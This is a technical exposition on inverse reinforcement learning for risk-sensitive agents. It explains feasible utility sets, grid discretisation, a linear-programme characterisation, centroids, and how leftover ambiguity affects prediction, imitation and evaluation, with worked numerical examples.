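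The error from rounding depends on how steep the utility U is. If 1 is a multiple of ε₀, rounding changes each reward by at most ε₀/2 and the return by at most Hε₀/2. If the slope of U also never exceeds a constant L (U is L-Lipschitz), the expected utility of any policy changes by at most LHε₀/2. Rounding may therefore make the policy that is best for the rounded rewards look better than it is by that much, and the truly best policy look worse by the same amount. Choosing the first policy instead of the second loses at most LHε₀ in expected utility. In the 30-step task with L = 1, this bound is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 30.

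The square root does not satisfy the condition, because its slope is infinite at zero. Rounding still works, but the error bound shrinks more slowly as the grid gets finer. Since |√a − √b| ≤ √|a − b|, dividing ε₀ by four only halves the bound.

While acting, the agent should add up the rounded rewards, not the true ones. Wu and Xu show that when U is Lipschitz, the expected utility of the best policy changes gradually with y, but the expected utility of an arbitrary policy may not. A policy can choose the safe action at one total and the risky action at the next, so looking up an action under a slightly wrong total can have a large effect.

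Wu and Xu also consider an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities but can sample transitions from a simulator. The number of samples their algorithm needs to find a policy within ε of the best grows as H⁷SAL²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many samples, as it does for a risk-neutral agent. The extra samples needed to track the total are reflected in the powers of H and L.

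### Utilities that need no memory

A risk-neutral agent can ignore the reward y it has already collected. If U(G) = G, then E[U(y + R)] = y + E[R], so y adds the same amount to every option.

Exponential utilities also have this property. They take the form

U(G) = (1 − e^(−βG))/β,

where a positive β makes the agent risk-averse and a negative β makes it risk-seeking. Since e^(−β(y + R)) equals e^(−βy) · e^(−βR), the money already collected multiplies the random part by the same positive number under every action, and this cannot change which action is best. Bäuerle and Rieder show that the recursion then no longer needs y. For a risk-averse agent, it becomes

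W_{H+1}(s) = 1

W_h(s) = min over actions a of e^(−βr_h(s, a)) · Σ_{s′} p_h(s′ | s, a) · W_{h+1}(s′).

For a risk-seeking agent, the minimum becomes a maximum. In both cases the best expected utility from (s, y) is (1 − e^(−βy)W_h(s))/β.

In the wallet example, an exponential agent at the counter takes the safe option if β is above about 0.0096 per euro and the risky option if β is below that, whichever wallet it has. At the threshold, it is indifferent between the two options with either wallet. An observer who sees the agent take the safe option with an empty wallet and the risky option with a full one can exclude the linear utility and every exponential utility except the one at the threshold. If the observer also knows that the agent's preferences were strict, they can exclude that one too.

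Only linear and exponential utilities let the agent ignore y, the reward it has already collected, in every task. If y never affects the agent's choice between gambles, then U(x) and U(y + x), as functions of x, rank all gambles in the same order. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, one must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so U(y + x) = a(y)U(x) + b(y) with a(y) positive. The only continuous, strictly increasing functions that satisfy this equation for every y are the linear and exponential ones.

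Economists express the same fact with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −U″/U′, which measures how strongly the utility function curves relative to its slope. The coefficient is zero for a linear utility and β at every level of wealth for an exponential one. For the square root it is 1/(2x), which falls from 0.01 per euro at 50 euros to 0.0005 at 1,000.

Exponential utility has dominated research on risk-sensitive decision processes since Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced it to the field in 1972. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, attribute its popularity mainly to its mathematical convenience. When β is small, maximising expected exponential utility is roughly the same as maximising the mean return minus β/2 times its variance. The drawback is that an exponential agent must treat a given gamble the same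 way however rich it is.

Exponential agents can ignore the past only because the return is a sum of rewards. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) considers objectives that depend on how often the agent visits each state, such as having a robot explore three rooms as evenly as possible. With these objectives, even an exponential agent may need to remember where it has been.

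A Markovian policy is not by itself evidence of a linear or exponential utility, because the state may already contain the total reward so far. In a casino game that Bäuerle and Rieder analyse, a gambler decides how much of her capital to stake on each of several independent bets, and the state is her current capital. If her utility is a power of her final capital, she always stakes the same fraction, however much she has and however many bets remain. With a square-root utility and a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet, that fraction is 5/13, or about 38%, whereas a risk-neutral gambler would stake everything every time.

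The task may also fail to reveal that the agent's attitude to risk changes with its wealth. An agent that chooses the safe option at the counter with either wallet could have either an exponential utility with a large β or a piecewise linear utility that bends sharply at 50 and 1,050 euros.

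## The set of utility functions that make a policy optimal

Those two utilities explain the safe choices equally well, and so do infinitely many others. The feasible utility set contains every utility function under which no other policy has a higher expected utility than the observed one. Lazzati and Metelli consider only functions in the class they fixed earlier, so each member of the set is continuous and strictly increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. For now, the observer knows the policy, the rewards and the transition probabilities exactly, so any remaining ambiguity is not due to a shortage of data.

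### One inequality for each alternative policy

A policy affects expected utility only through its return distribution. If η_π(G) is the probability that policy π ends with return G, its expected utility is

Σ_G η_π(G) · U(G).

The task and the policy fix the probabilities, so the expected utility is a weighted sum of values of U. It is therefore linear in U, even when U is nonlinear in G. For example, the expected utility under the average of two utility functions is the average of the two expected utilities.

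Let η_E be the return distribution of the observed policy. An alternative policy π does no better than the observed one if

Σ_G [η_E(G) − η_π(G)] · U(G) ≥ 0.

This is the inequality for a choice between two lotteries, where the observed policy is the chosen lottery and π is the rejected one. Each alternative policy adds one such inequality. A finite task has finitely many deterministic policies, and the return distribution of a randomised policy is a mixture of their return distributions, so the inequalities for the deterministic policies are enough.

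The feasible utility set is convex. If U₁ and U₂ both fit the behaviour, so does any weighted average of them, because the average satisfies every inequality they both satisfy. The average is also continuous and strictly increasing, with the same values at the endpoints. The inequalities involve U only at returns that some policy can produce, so between those returns U can increase in any continuous and strictly increasing way.

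In the wallet example, we get the two earlier conditions for the third-row policy, one on U(50) and one on U(1,050), by comparing it with "always risky" and "always safe". Comparing it with the reversed policy gives only the sum of these two conditions, so it adds no further constraint.

### A two-step example

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the set with a two-step task (H = 2). At the first step, the agent chooses between action a₁, which gives an immediate reward of 1, and a₂, which gives 0.5. It collects a second reward at the next step. The table shows the probabilities of the possible returns.

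| Action | Return 1 | Return 1.5 | Return 2 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (chosen) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
| a₂ (rejected) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.40 |

The observed agent takes a₁, so

0.1U(2) + 0.5U(1.5) + 0.4U(1) ≥ 0.8U(1.5) + 0.2U(1).

Because U(2) = 2, this simplifies to

U(1.5) ≤ 2/3 + (2/3)U(1).

The condition is easier to interpret if we remove what the two actions have in common. Both give at least a 50% chance of 1.5 and a 20% chance of 1. In the remaining 30% of cases, a₂ always gives 1.5, while a₁ gives 2 a third of the time and 1 otherwise. So the agent has shown that it likes this gamble, which averages only 4/3, at least as much as a sure 1.5.

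A risk-neutral agent would not accept it, because with U(G) = G the condition would require 1.5 to be at most 4/3. No concave utility satisfies the condition either. Concavity requires U(1.5) to be at least the average of U(1) and U(2), which is 1 + ½U(1). Both requirements can hold only if U(1) is at least 2, but a strictly increasing utility has U(1) below U(2) = 2.

The condition also excludes mildly convex utilities, because it requires U to increase at least twice as much from 1.5 to 2 as from 1 to 1.5.

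| Utility function | U(1) | U(1.5) | Highest U(1.5) allowed | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(2G) | 1.414 | 1.732 | 1.609 | No |
| G | 1 | 1.5 | 1.333 | No |
| G²/2 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1 | No |
| G³/4 | 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.833 | No |
| G⁴/8 | 0.125 | 0.633 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Straight lines through U(1) = 1.5 and U(1.5) = 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.667 | Yes |

The choice of a₁ shows only that the agent seeks risk somewhere between returns of 1 and 2. It may still avoid other gambles. For example, an agent with the utility in the last row prefers a certain return of 1 to a 70% chance of 2 and a 30% chance of 0, since 1.5 is more than 0.7 × 2.

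We can plot the set with U(1) on the horizontal axis and U(1.5) on the vertical axis. Before the choice, the observer knows only that 0 < U(1) < U(1.5) < 2, which gives a triangle of area 2. The utilities that fit the choice lie in a smaller triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 2/3) and (2, 2) and an area of 2/3. So one choice removes two thirds of the area but leaves a two-dimensional region. The areas are not probabilities, since nothing implies that every point is equally likely. On the edge where U(1.5) = 2/3 + (2/3)U(1), the agent is indifferent between the actions. These utilities belong to the set because a policy can be optimal without being the only optimal one.

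Each point in the triangle also represents many utility functions. No policy can produce a return of 0.5, for example, so U(0.5) can be any number between 0 and U(1).

### When no utility fits

The set is empty if and only if some policy, possibly randomised, has a return distribution that strictly first-order dominates that of the observed policy. This follows from the mixture test for choices between lotteries.

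A randomised policy can dominate an agent's choice even when no single alternative does. Suppose an agent chooses a lottery that gives 2 with probability 0.2, 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, when it could have taken a sure return of 1 or an even chance of 2 or nothing. Neither alternative dominates the lottery, but tossing a coin to decide between them does. The coin toss gives at least 1 with probability 0.75, against 0.7 for the lottery, and gives 2 with probability 0.25, against 0.2. Every strictly increasing utility therefore ranks at least one of the two alternatives above the lottery.

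If a task involves no chance, every admissible utility function makes the same policies optimal, so the set for a given policy contains either all of these functions or none.

### Where the observed choices have to be optimal

The inequalities so far compare whole policies. An equivalent condition compares single actions in the enlarged state (s, y). As before, V_h(s, y) is the highest expected utility the agent can reach from there at step h. Let Q_h(s, y, a) be the expected utility if it takes action a there and then continues in the best possible way. Lazzati and Metelli state that U belongs to the feasible utility set if and only if

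Q_h(s, y, observed action) ≥ Q_h(s, y, a) for every action a,

at every combination of state, step and collected reward that the observed agent reaches with positive probability.

They only sketch a proof, but a short accounting argument is enough. Follow V along a run of the observed agent. If the agent takes a best action, the expected value of V stays the same from one step to the next. If it takes a worse one, the expected value falls by V_h(s, y) − Q_h(s, y, observed action). At the end of the run, V is the utility of the return. So the expected utility that the agent loses over the whole task is

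Σ P_h(s, y) · [V_h(s, y) − Q_h(s, y, observed action)],

where the sum runs over all steps and enlarged states, and P_h(s, y) is the probability that the agent is in state s with reward y at step h. No term is negative. The total is therefore zero exactly when the observed action is a best action wherever P_h(s, y) is positive.

In the wallet example, the agent can reach the counter with an empty wallet or with 1,000 euros. The local condition gives one comparison for each case, and these comparisons are the two inequalities that remained after we discarded the redundant one.

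Enlarged states that the agent never reaches have probability zero, so its plans for them drop out of the sum. The options available there still matter, because they affect how good the rejected actions were. Suppose an agent with nothing takes 50 euros for certain over an even chance of 150 euros or nothing, and anyone who wins the 150 euros can swap them for an even chance of 700 euros or nothing. The agent never reaches the second offer, so the observer doesn't learn whether it would swap. It could even plan to make the worse choice there without lowering its expected utility.

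The offer still makes the rejected gamble more attractive. For the safe choice to be optimal, U(50) must now be at least half of U(150) and at least a quarter of U(700). The square root satisfies both conditions, since √50 is about 7.07 and the two bounds are 6.12 and 6.61. The utility x^0.6 satisfies the first condition, with 10.46 against 10.11, but not the second, which requires 12.73. An option the agent never used therefore removes x^0.6 from the set.

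Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, make the same distinction for unknown rewards. Earlier definitions required the observed policy to be optimal in every state at every step. Theirs requires only that the policy maximise the expected return from the start, so more rewards qualify. They argue that the stricter requirement is unnecessary because an agent trained on one of the additional rewards would also avoid the states where its actions might differ from the observed policy's.

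An observer still needs the transition probabilities in places that the agent avoids, and a fixed set of recordings may contain no data from those places. Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose estimating both the largest learnable set inside the feasible set and the smallest learnable set that contains the feasible set.

### The corresponding set of rewards

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed policy maximises the expected return. Ng and Russell characterised these rewards in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and suggested rules for choosing one. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues studied the set itself and how errors in estimating it affect later decisions.

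For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that generates the whole set:

r_h(s, a) = W_h(s) − Σ_{s′} p_h(s′ | s, a) · W_{h+1}(s′) − A_h(s, a).

Here W_h(s) can be any number for each state and step, with W = 0 after the last step. A_h(s, a) is zero for actions the agent takes and any non-negative number for the others. In the resulting reward function, W_h(s) is the expected return from state s under the observed policy, and A_h(s, a) is how much the agent would lose by taking action a once and then returning to that policy. The only other restriction is that rewards must stay between −1 and 1.

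Setting every W and A to zero gives the zero reward, which fits any behaviour. Setting W to zero and A to 1 for every untaken action gives a reward of 0 for the agent's action and −1 for any other. For any deterministic Markovian policy, this reward makes that policy the only optimal one. An observer who can choose the reward freely can therefore never conclude that such a policy is irrational. An observer who knows the reward sometimes can, because the feasible utility set may be empty.

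Restricting the reward makes the two problems more alike. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) considers rewards that depend only on the state, in tasks that never end. Each alternative action in each state gives one linear inequality on the reward, and the paper describes a case in which only the zero reward satisfies all of them. In fact, any constant reward also satisfies them, because it gives every policy the same return, so the claim should be that no non-constant reward does. With this correction, the comparison with utilities holds, and some policies have no informative explanation in either problem.

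The feasible reward set can also leave out the agent's true reward if the agent is not risk-neutral. In the wallet example, a step reward can explain the square-root agent's two different actions at the counter only by making them equally good. But under the true reward in euros, the toss is better because it pays more on average. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) argue in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* that the same can happen with a different kind of agent, whose objective is a concave function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there.

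### What the restrictions on U exclude

A constant utility would make every policy optimal, as the zero reward does. The normalisation U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H rules out constant utilities and also removes rescaled copies of a utility. The feasible reward set keeps rescaled copies; for example, half of a feasible reward is also feasible.

Strict monotonicity is needed as well as the normalisation. In the two-step example, every possible return lies between 1 and 2. A function that rises from 0 to 2 as the return goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat, satisfies U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2. But it gives both actions an expected utility of 2, so it would fit either choice. This function is the corner (2, 2) of the triangle, and only strict monotonicity excludes it. The same condition excludes the corner (0, 0), where the agent cares only about reaching a return of 2.

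Functions very close to these corners remain in the set. With U(1) = 1.98 and U(1.5) = 1.985, action a₁ is better than a₂ by only 0.0005. If U(1.5) is 1.99 instead, a₂ is better by 0.001 and the function is outside the set, though an observer who tolerates losses of that size would have to include it.

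## Describing the set with few numbers and inequalities

The definition of the feasible utility set is exact but hard to use. A utility function has a value at every return between 0 and H, so an observer can't write it down as a list. Every deterministic policy also adds an inequality. A small task with 10 states, 2 actions and 30 steps has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) deterministic Markovian policies, and many more policies that depend on the reward collected so far.

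### Why the formula for rewards does not carry over

For unknown rewards, the formula that Metelli and colleagues use avoids this problem because every combination of state, action and step has its own reward. Each reward therefore appears in only one equation, so the equations never conflict, whatever expected returns W and losses A the observer picks.

Utilities offer much less freedom because the same U applies in every state. If totals in the 30-step task lie on a grid of width 0.01, the observed action may have to beat its alternative at up to 435,300 combinations of step, state and collected reward. Only 3,001 values of U can be chosen to satisfy all these comparisons. If an observer chose the losses freely, there would almost never be a U that produced them.

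The same difficulty arises when some reward values are required to be equal. Metelli and colleagues show that a small error in the transition probabilities normally moves the feasible reward set only slightly, but that this no longer holds if the reward may depend only on the state and the step, or if it must be the same at every step. For each restriction, they construct a task in which an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities moves the set by a fixed distance.

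The set of utility functions that fit can jump in this way too. Suppose the observed action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.501 and otherwise 0, and the rejected action does the same with probability 0.5. Every utility function fits this choice, but none does if the first probability is really 0.499.

### A finite grid of returns

Lazzati and Metelli represent U by a finite list of its values at returns of 0, ε₀, 2ε₀ and so on. If H is a multiple of ε₀, the list has d = H/ε₀ + 1 numbers. (Their main text gives H/ε₀, which misses one endpoint.) In the wallet example, money is in thousands of euros and ε₀ = 0.01, so the grid has a point every 10 euros. This loses no information because every possible return lies on the grid.

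In other tasks, some returns fall between grid points, so the observer has to limit how much U can change there, usually by again bounding the slope of U with a Lipschitz constant L. L must be at least 1, because U rises from 0 to H over a distance of H, and L = 1 allows only the risk-neutral utility.

Joining the grid values with straight lines gives a function that differs from U by at most Lε₀/4. The worst case is a U that climbs at slope L for half the gap between two grid points and is flat for the other half. With L = 2 and ε₀ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.005.

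The utility 2√G has no Lipschitz constant, but its values on this grid satisfy the limit if L is at least 20. The straight lines differ from the true curve by at most 0.05, and the largest difference occurs between returns of 0 and 0.01.

#### Moving the return distribution onto the grid

The observer must also express the observed policy's return distribution on the grid. Lazzati and Metelli do this with a categorical projection, which splits the probability of each return between its two neighbours. A return y between grid points yᵢ and yᵢ₊₁ gives

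(yᵢ₊₁ − y)/ε₀ of its probability to yᵢ and (y − yᵢ)/ε₀ to yᵢ₊₁.

For example, suppose the grid has width 0.1 and the policy returns 0.73 with probability 0.4. The projection splits that probability, assigning 0.28 to 0.7 and 0.12 to 0.8. The closer neighbour gets the larger share, and the average return stays the same. Moving all the probability to 0.7 would have lowered the average.

The expected utility after projection equals the expected value of the straight-line version of U before projection. So if U is increasing and L-Lipschitz, the projection changes the expected utility by at most Lε₀/4. Lazzati and Metelli prove a much weaker bound, L√(2Hε₀). With H = 30, L = 2 and ε₀ = 0.01, their bound is about 1.55, compared with 0.005 for Lε₀/4.

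#### Fewer Lipschitz constraints

Lazzati and Metelli impose the Lipschitz limit on the grid with one constraint for every pair of grid points, so the number of constraints grows with d². Most are redundant. If U rises by at most Lε₀ between neighbouring points, it rises by at most kLε₀ over k gaps, which is what the constraint for points k gaps apart requires. For the 30-step task, 3,000 constraints on neighbouring points replace about 4.5 million on all pairs.

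Another 3,000 constraints keep U from decreasing, and two more fix U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. If a list of values satisfies all the constraints, joining the values with straight lines produces an increasing, L-Lipschitz function.

### One linear programme for the whole set

The planning recursion lets us replace the remaining inequalities, those for the separate policies, with a much shorter list. We derive this list from the recursion; it is not a theorem from Lazzati and Metelli. We assume for now that every reward is a multiple of ε₀.

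The recursion defines V_h(s, y) as a maximum over actions, which is not linear. But a number is at least as large as the maximum of several others if and only if it is at least as large as each of them. So let V_h(s, y) be an extra unknown for each step and enlarged state, and require

V_{H+1}(s, y) = U(y)

V_h(s, y) ≥ Σ_{s′} p_h(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′, y + r_h(s, a)) for every action a

V_1(s₀, 0) ≤ Σ_G η_E(G) · U(G).

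Here s₀ is the initial state and η_E is the return distribution of the observed policy. The claim is that U makes the observed policy optimal if and only if some V satisfies these conditions.

Suppose first that the observed policy is optimal under U, and let V be the true optimal values. These values satisfy the first two conditions by definition. The third holds because the observed policy achieves the best achievable expected utility.

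Now suppose that some V satisfies the conditions. At the end of the task, V equals the true optimal value. At each earlier step, V is at least as large as the value of every action, so working backwards shows that V is never below the true optimal value. The best achievable expected utility is therefore at most V_1(s₀, 0), which by the third condition is at most the expected utility of the observed policy. The observed policy is therefore optimal.

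All the conditions are linear in U and V, so minimising or maximising a linear expression under them is a linear programme, which efficient algorithms can solve. The programme has on the order of SH²/ε₀ unknowns and SAH²/ε₀ inequalities. For the 30-step task, there are 435,300 values of V, 3,001 values of U, 870,600 inequalities for the actions and about 6,000 for the shape of U. This programme is large, but an observer can write it down, unlike one with 2³⁰⁰ inequalities. Halving the grid width roughly doubles the programme's size.

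A similar idea has been used for decision trees, where the only payoff comes at the end. Lazzati and Metelli report that Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit worked backwards through such trees in 2001 to derive linear constraints on the utilities. Enlarged states take up less space than a tree because a tree gives each history its own branch.

#### Strict increases and rounding errors

A linear programme can require that U never decreases, but not that it strictly increases. To test whether a strictly increasing solution exists, the observer can require U to rise by at least δ between neighbouring grid points and maximise δ. If the largest possible δ is zero, no such solution exists. If it is positive, mixing a small share of the strictly increasing solution into any solution with flat stretches gives a strictly increasing utility that still satisfies every condition. Strictly increasing utilities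 can therefore come arbitrarily close to the programme's highest and lowest values, even if none reaches them exactly.

Rounding the rewards can make some alternative look slightly better than it is, so the agent's true utility may narrowly fail the third condition. To make sure it passes, the observer can add LHε₀/2 to the right-hand side for the rounding and Lε₀/4 for the projection. In the 30-step task with L = 2, these terms add up to 0.305 on a utility scale from 0 to 30. The extra allowance also admits some utilities that do not fit exactly.

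### The lowest and highest compatible utility

The programme can show how much the behaviour reveals about U at a particular return. The earlier agent chooses 50 euros for certain over an even chance of 150, where anyone who wins the 150 can swap it for an even chance of 700. Set U(0) = 0 and U(700) = 1, and let U be at most five times as steep as the straight line between those points.

Write V_win for the value of having just won 150 euros. The value at the start must equal U(50), since the conditions require it to be at least U(50) and at most U(50). The remaining conditions are

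V_win ≥ U(150), V_win ≥ ½ and U(50) ≥ ½V_win,

together with the limits on the shape of U. The table gives the lowest and highest values that the programme allows.

| | Before the choice | After the choice |
|---|---|---|
| U(50) | 0 to 0.357 | 0.25 to 0.357 |
| U(150) | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.714 |

The lower limit of 0.25 on U(50) comes from the swap, which the agent never reaches. The upper limit comes entirely from the assumption about steepness, and without that assumption U(50) could be anything up to 1. An observer who reports such a range should say which limit depends on the assumption.

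Other assumptions about the shape of U can be added to the programme if they are linear. Concavity, for example, requires that the slope between neighbouring returns never increases. With the choice taken into account, adding concavity raises the lowest possible U(150) from 0.25 to about 0.365 and leaves the other three limits unchanged.

The observer can also minimise and maximise the difference in expected utility between two lotteries across all compatible utilities. If both results have the same sign, the same lottery is better under every compatible utility. For this agent, 50 euros for certain is better than a 20% chance of 700 under every compatible utility, because U(50) is at least 0.25. If the chance of winning 700 is 30%, the better option depends on which compatible utility is used.

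Ranges for single returns can leave out much of what the behaviour reveals. In the two-step example, observing action a₁ removed two thirds of the triangle of possible utilities. But with no limit on steepness, the programme still gives a range from 0 to 2 for both U(1) and U(1.5), because the choice restricts only which combinations of the two values are possible.

With L = 1.5 and a grid of width 0.5, the choice does narrow the ranges. The lowest U(1) rises from 0.5 to 0.875, and the highest U(1.5) falls from 2 to about 1.67.

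### Testing one utility at a time

An observer who already has a candidate utility can test it without the whole programme. They can compute the best achievable expected utility under the candidate and subtract what the observed policy achieves. The difference is the candidate's non-compatibility, and the observer accepts the candidate if the difference is zero. For the 30-step task, the planning takes about 9 million multiplications and must be repeated for each further candidate.

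In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) propose the corresponding test for rewards. They prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible reward set efficiently when the state space is large, even if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear combinations of known features. Under the same linear structure, their algorithm can efficiently measure how compatible a given reward is. The linear programme for utilities also becomes inefficient when the state space is large, because it needs a separate unknown for every enlarged state.

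Lazzati and colleagues also consider agents whose loss from imperfect behaviour lies within a known range. The linear programme can easily include an upper limit on this loss, added to the right-hand side of the third condition. It can't include a lower limit, because the average of two utilities that each imply a large enough loss may imply a loss below the limit. The resulting set may therefore not be convex, and a list of linear inequalities can't describe a non-convex set.

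When a candidate utility fails the test, planning has found a policy that beats the observed one, and the candidate violates the inequality for that policy. The observer can thus build the list of inequalities gradually. They start with only the limits on the shape of U, find the lowest U(50), test the utility that attains it, add the violated inequality if the test fails, and repeat until a utility passes. The process ends because there are finitely many deterministic policies, and it may need only a small fraction of their inequalities.

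### Choosing a single representative

Many applications need a single utility function, and the simplest method is to take whichever compatible one the solver finds. Linear programming solvers often return corners of the set, which tend to be extreme utility functions. In the two-step example, each of the triangle's three corners gives the same utility to two different returns, so none of them belongs to the feasible set.

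Maximising the smallest increase in utility between consecutive returns (0, 1, 1.5 and 2) avoids this, and gives U(1) = 0.5 and U(1.5) = 1. But this utility function makes the agent indifferent between the two actions, so it is an odd summary of an agent that chose one of them.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares ways of acting on an ambiguous reward in a new environment. Methods that pick any compatible reward are too optimistic, and they often failed in earlier experiments. One alternative is the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all compatible rewards, but it can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss.

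To minimise the average loss, the observer can compute the average of the compatible rewards, called the centroid, and plan with it. This works because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average over many rewards equals its expected return under the average reward.

The feasible reward set in their setting is unbounded, so they have to restrict it before averaging. They restrict the optimal values and the losses from other actions, which gives every deterministic policy a set of rewards with the same volume. The more obvious choice, restricting rewards to between −1 and 1, would make some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed the agent.

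In every state that an optimal, deterministic agent visits, the rescaled centroid is 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other action. An observer can estimate it from recordings alone, without knowing the transition probabilities.

The simplicity has a drawback. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli moved the task to a grid world where each arrow action takes the agent in the opposite direction. An agent planning with the centroid tried to repeat the observed actions, even though they now led the other way.

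#### Centroids of utilities

The argument for averaging also works for utilities, because expected utility is linear in U. Planning with the centroid of the feasible utility set minimises the average loss over that set. The set is convex, so the centroid is compatible with the behaviour. The simple formula does not apply here, because it relies on choosing the values and losses separately in each state. An observer could approximate the centroid by averaging the points of a long random walk through the set, using the membership test to keep the walk inside.

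The centroid depends on which returns the observer includes. In the two-step example, the triangle of pairs (U(1), U(1.5)) has its centroid at U(1) = 0.667 and U(1.5) = 0.889. If the observer also includes U(0.5), which the behaviour allows to be anywhere between 0 and U(1), the centroid moves to U(1) = 1 and U(1.5) = 1.167. It moves because a larger U(1) allows a wider range of values for U(0.5), so pairs with a large U(1) get more weight in the average.

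Using one centroid instead of the other can change the predicted choice. Given a choice between a certain return of 1 and a 45% chance of 2, an agent whose utility function is the first centroid takes the gamble, while an agent whose utility function is the second takes the certain return.

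## What the remaining ambiguity costs, and how more environments reduce it

Both centroids fit the behaviour, but they predict different choices. How much this disagreement matters depends on what the observer wants the utility for. For each of three uses (prediction, imitation and evaluation), Lazzati and Metelli construct a small task in which two compatible utilities lead to very different results. Each task has two steps, so every utility has U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2.

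### Predicting choices in a new task

An observer correctly predicts an agent's behavior in a new task if the inferred utility and the agent's utility make the same policies optimal there. In the prediction example, the agent chooses a₁ over a₂, and the new task changes only the results of a₂.

| Action | Return 0 | Return 0.25 | Return 0.75 | Return 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (chosen; the same in both tasks) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
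| a₂ in the observed task (rejected) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| a₂ in the new task | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The observed choice implies that U(0.25) + U(0.75) is at most U(1). In the new task, a₁ is better if the same sum is more than 0.2 × U(1). So the observer has an upper limit on the sum, but the prediction requires a lower one. These two utilities both respect the upper limit:

| U(0.25) | U(0.75) | U(1) | Expected utility of a₁ in the new task | Expected utility of a₂ in the new task |
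|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.505 | 0.597 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.7475 | 0.597 |

They predict opposite choices, even though the new task involves no returns that the old one lacked.

The utility in the first row is very unusual, because it stays almost flat up to 0.75 and then climbs by 1.97 over the next quarter. Less extreme utilities tend to agree on a₁. Among power utilities, which are proportional to Gᵏ, the observed choice requires k to be at least 1, and the prediction switches to a₂ only when k exceeds about 5.6. If the slope of U never exceeds 1.5, every compatible utility predicts a₁, because U(1) is at least 0.5 and U(0.75) is at least U(1) − 0.375, which is at least a quarter of U(1).

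A change in the rewards can reverse the prediction with much milder utilities. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a₁ first gives returns of 0 or 1 with even odds, while a₂ gives 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 1.5 with probability 0.1. The agent takes a₁, so

U(1.5) ≤ 5U(1) − 9U(0.5).

(The published proof has this inequality reversed, which would exclude both utilities it then uses.) Both utilities have U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1.5) = 1.5, but U(1) is 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other. The right-hand side is 3.6 for one and 3.1 for the other, so both satisfy the inequality easily.

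The transition probabilities stay the same, but under the new rewards a₁ returns 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and a₂ returns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Under both utilities, a₁ is worth 0.8. If U(1) = 0.9, a₂ is worth 0.81 and the agent takes it. If U(1) = 0.8, a₂ is worth only 0.72 and the agent takes a₁. A slope limit of 1.5 does not settle which action the agent will take. It rules out the utility with U(1) = 0.9, but it allows one with U(0.5) = 0.1, U(1) = 0.85 and U(1.5) = 1.25, under which the agent also takes a₂.

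A wrong prediction may lead to only a small loss. If the observer chose a₁ on behalf of the agent with U(1) = 0.9, that agent would lose 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2. In the example with new transition probabilities, the agent would lose 0.092 or 0.1505 if the observer acted on the wrong utility, depending on which of the two utilities is true.

### Imitation and evaluation

To imitate an agent, a designer maximises the inferred utility and hopes that the resulting policy also has a high expected utility for the agent. Lazzati and Metelli show that this can fail badly, using an example with three actions. Action a₁ gives 0.5 for certain, a₂ gives 1 with probability 0.09 and 0 otherwise, and a₃ always gives 0. The observed agent takes a₁.

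One compatible utility has U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1) = 0.1/0.09, or about 1.11, so a₁ and a₂ tie at 0.1. Another has U(0.5) = 1.099 and U(1) = 1.1, so a₁ is worth 1.099 and a₂ is worth 0.099. A designer who relies on the first utility may pick a₂, which loses exactly 1 under the second, half of the scale. If the imitator takes a₃ with probability α and a₂ otherwise, it loses 0.1α under the first utility and 1 + 0.099α under the second. So for any loss up to 0.1 under the first utility, some policy has that loss and still loses at least 1 under the second.

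The problem does not require an exact tie. With U(1) = 1.11, a₁ is better than a₂ by only 0.0001, so a planner that tolerates small errors may still choose a₂. In the observed task, the designer can avoid the problem by copying the agent's actions without inferring a utility, as Lazzati and Metelli point out. The designer needs the inferred utility when the imitator has to act outside that task.

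Evaluation is more demanding, because the observer wants to know how much the agent would value any policy, including bad ones. Lazzati and Metelli measure how much two utilities disagree by the largest difference in the expected utility they assign to any one policy. In their example, the agent can get 0, 1 or 2 for certain and takes 2. Every admissible utility fits that choice. If one utility has U(1) = 0.1 and another has U(1) = 1.1, their values for the action that leads to 1 differ by 1. The difference can be almost 2, since U(1) = 0.01 and U(1) = 1.99 also fit.

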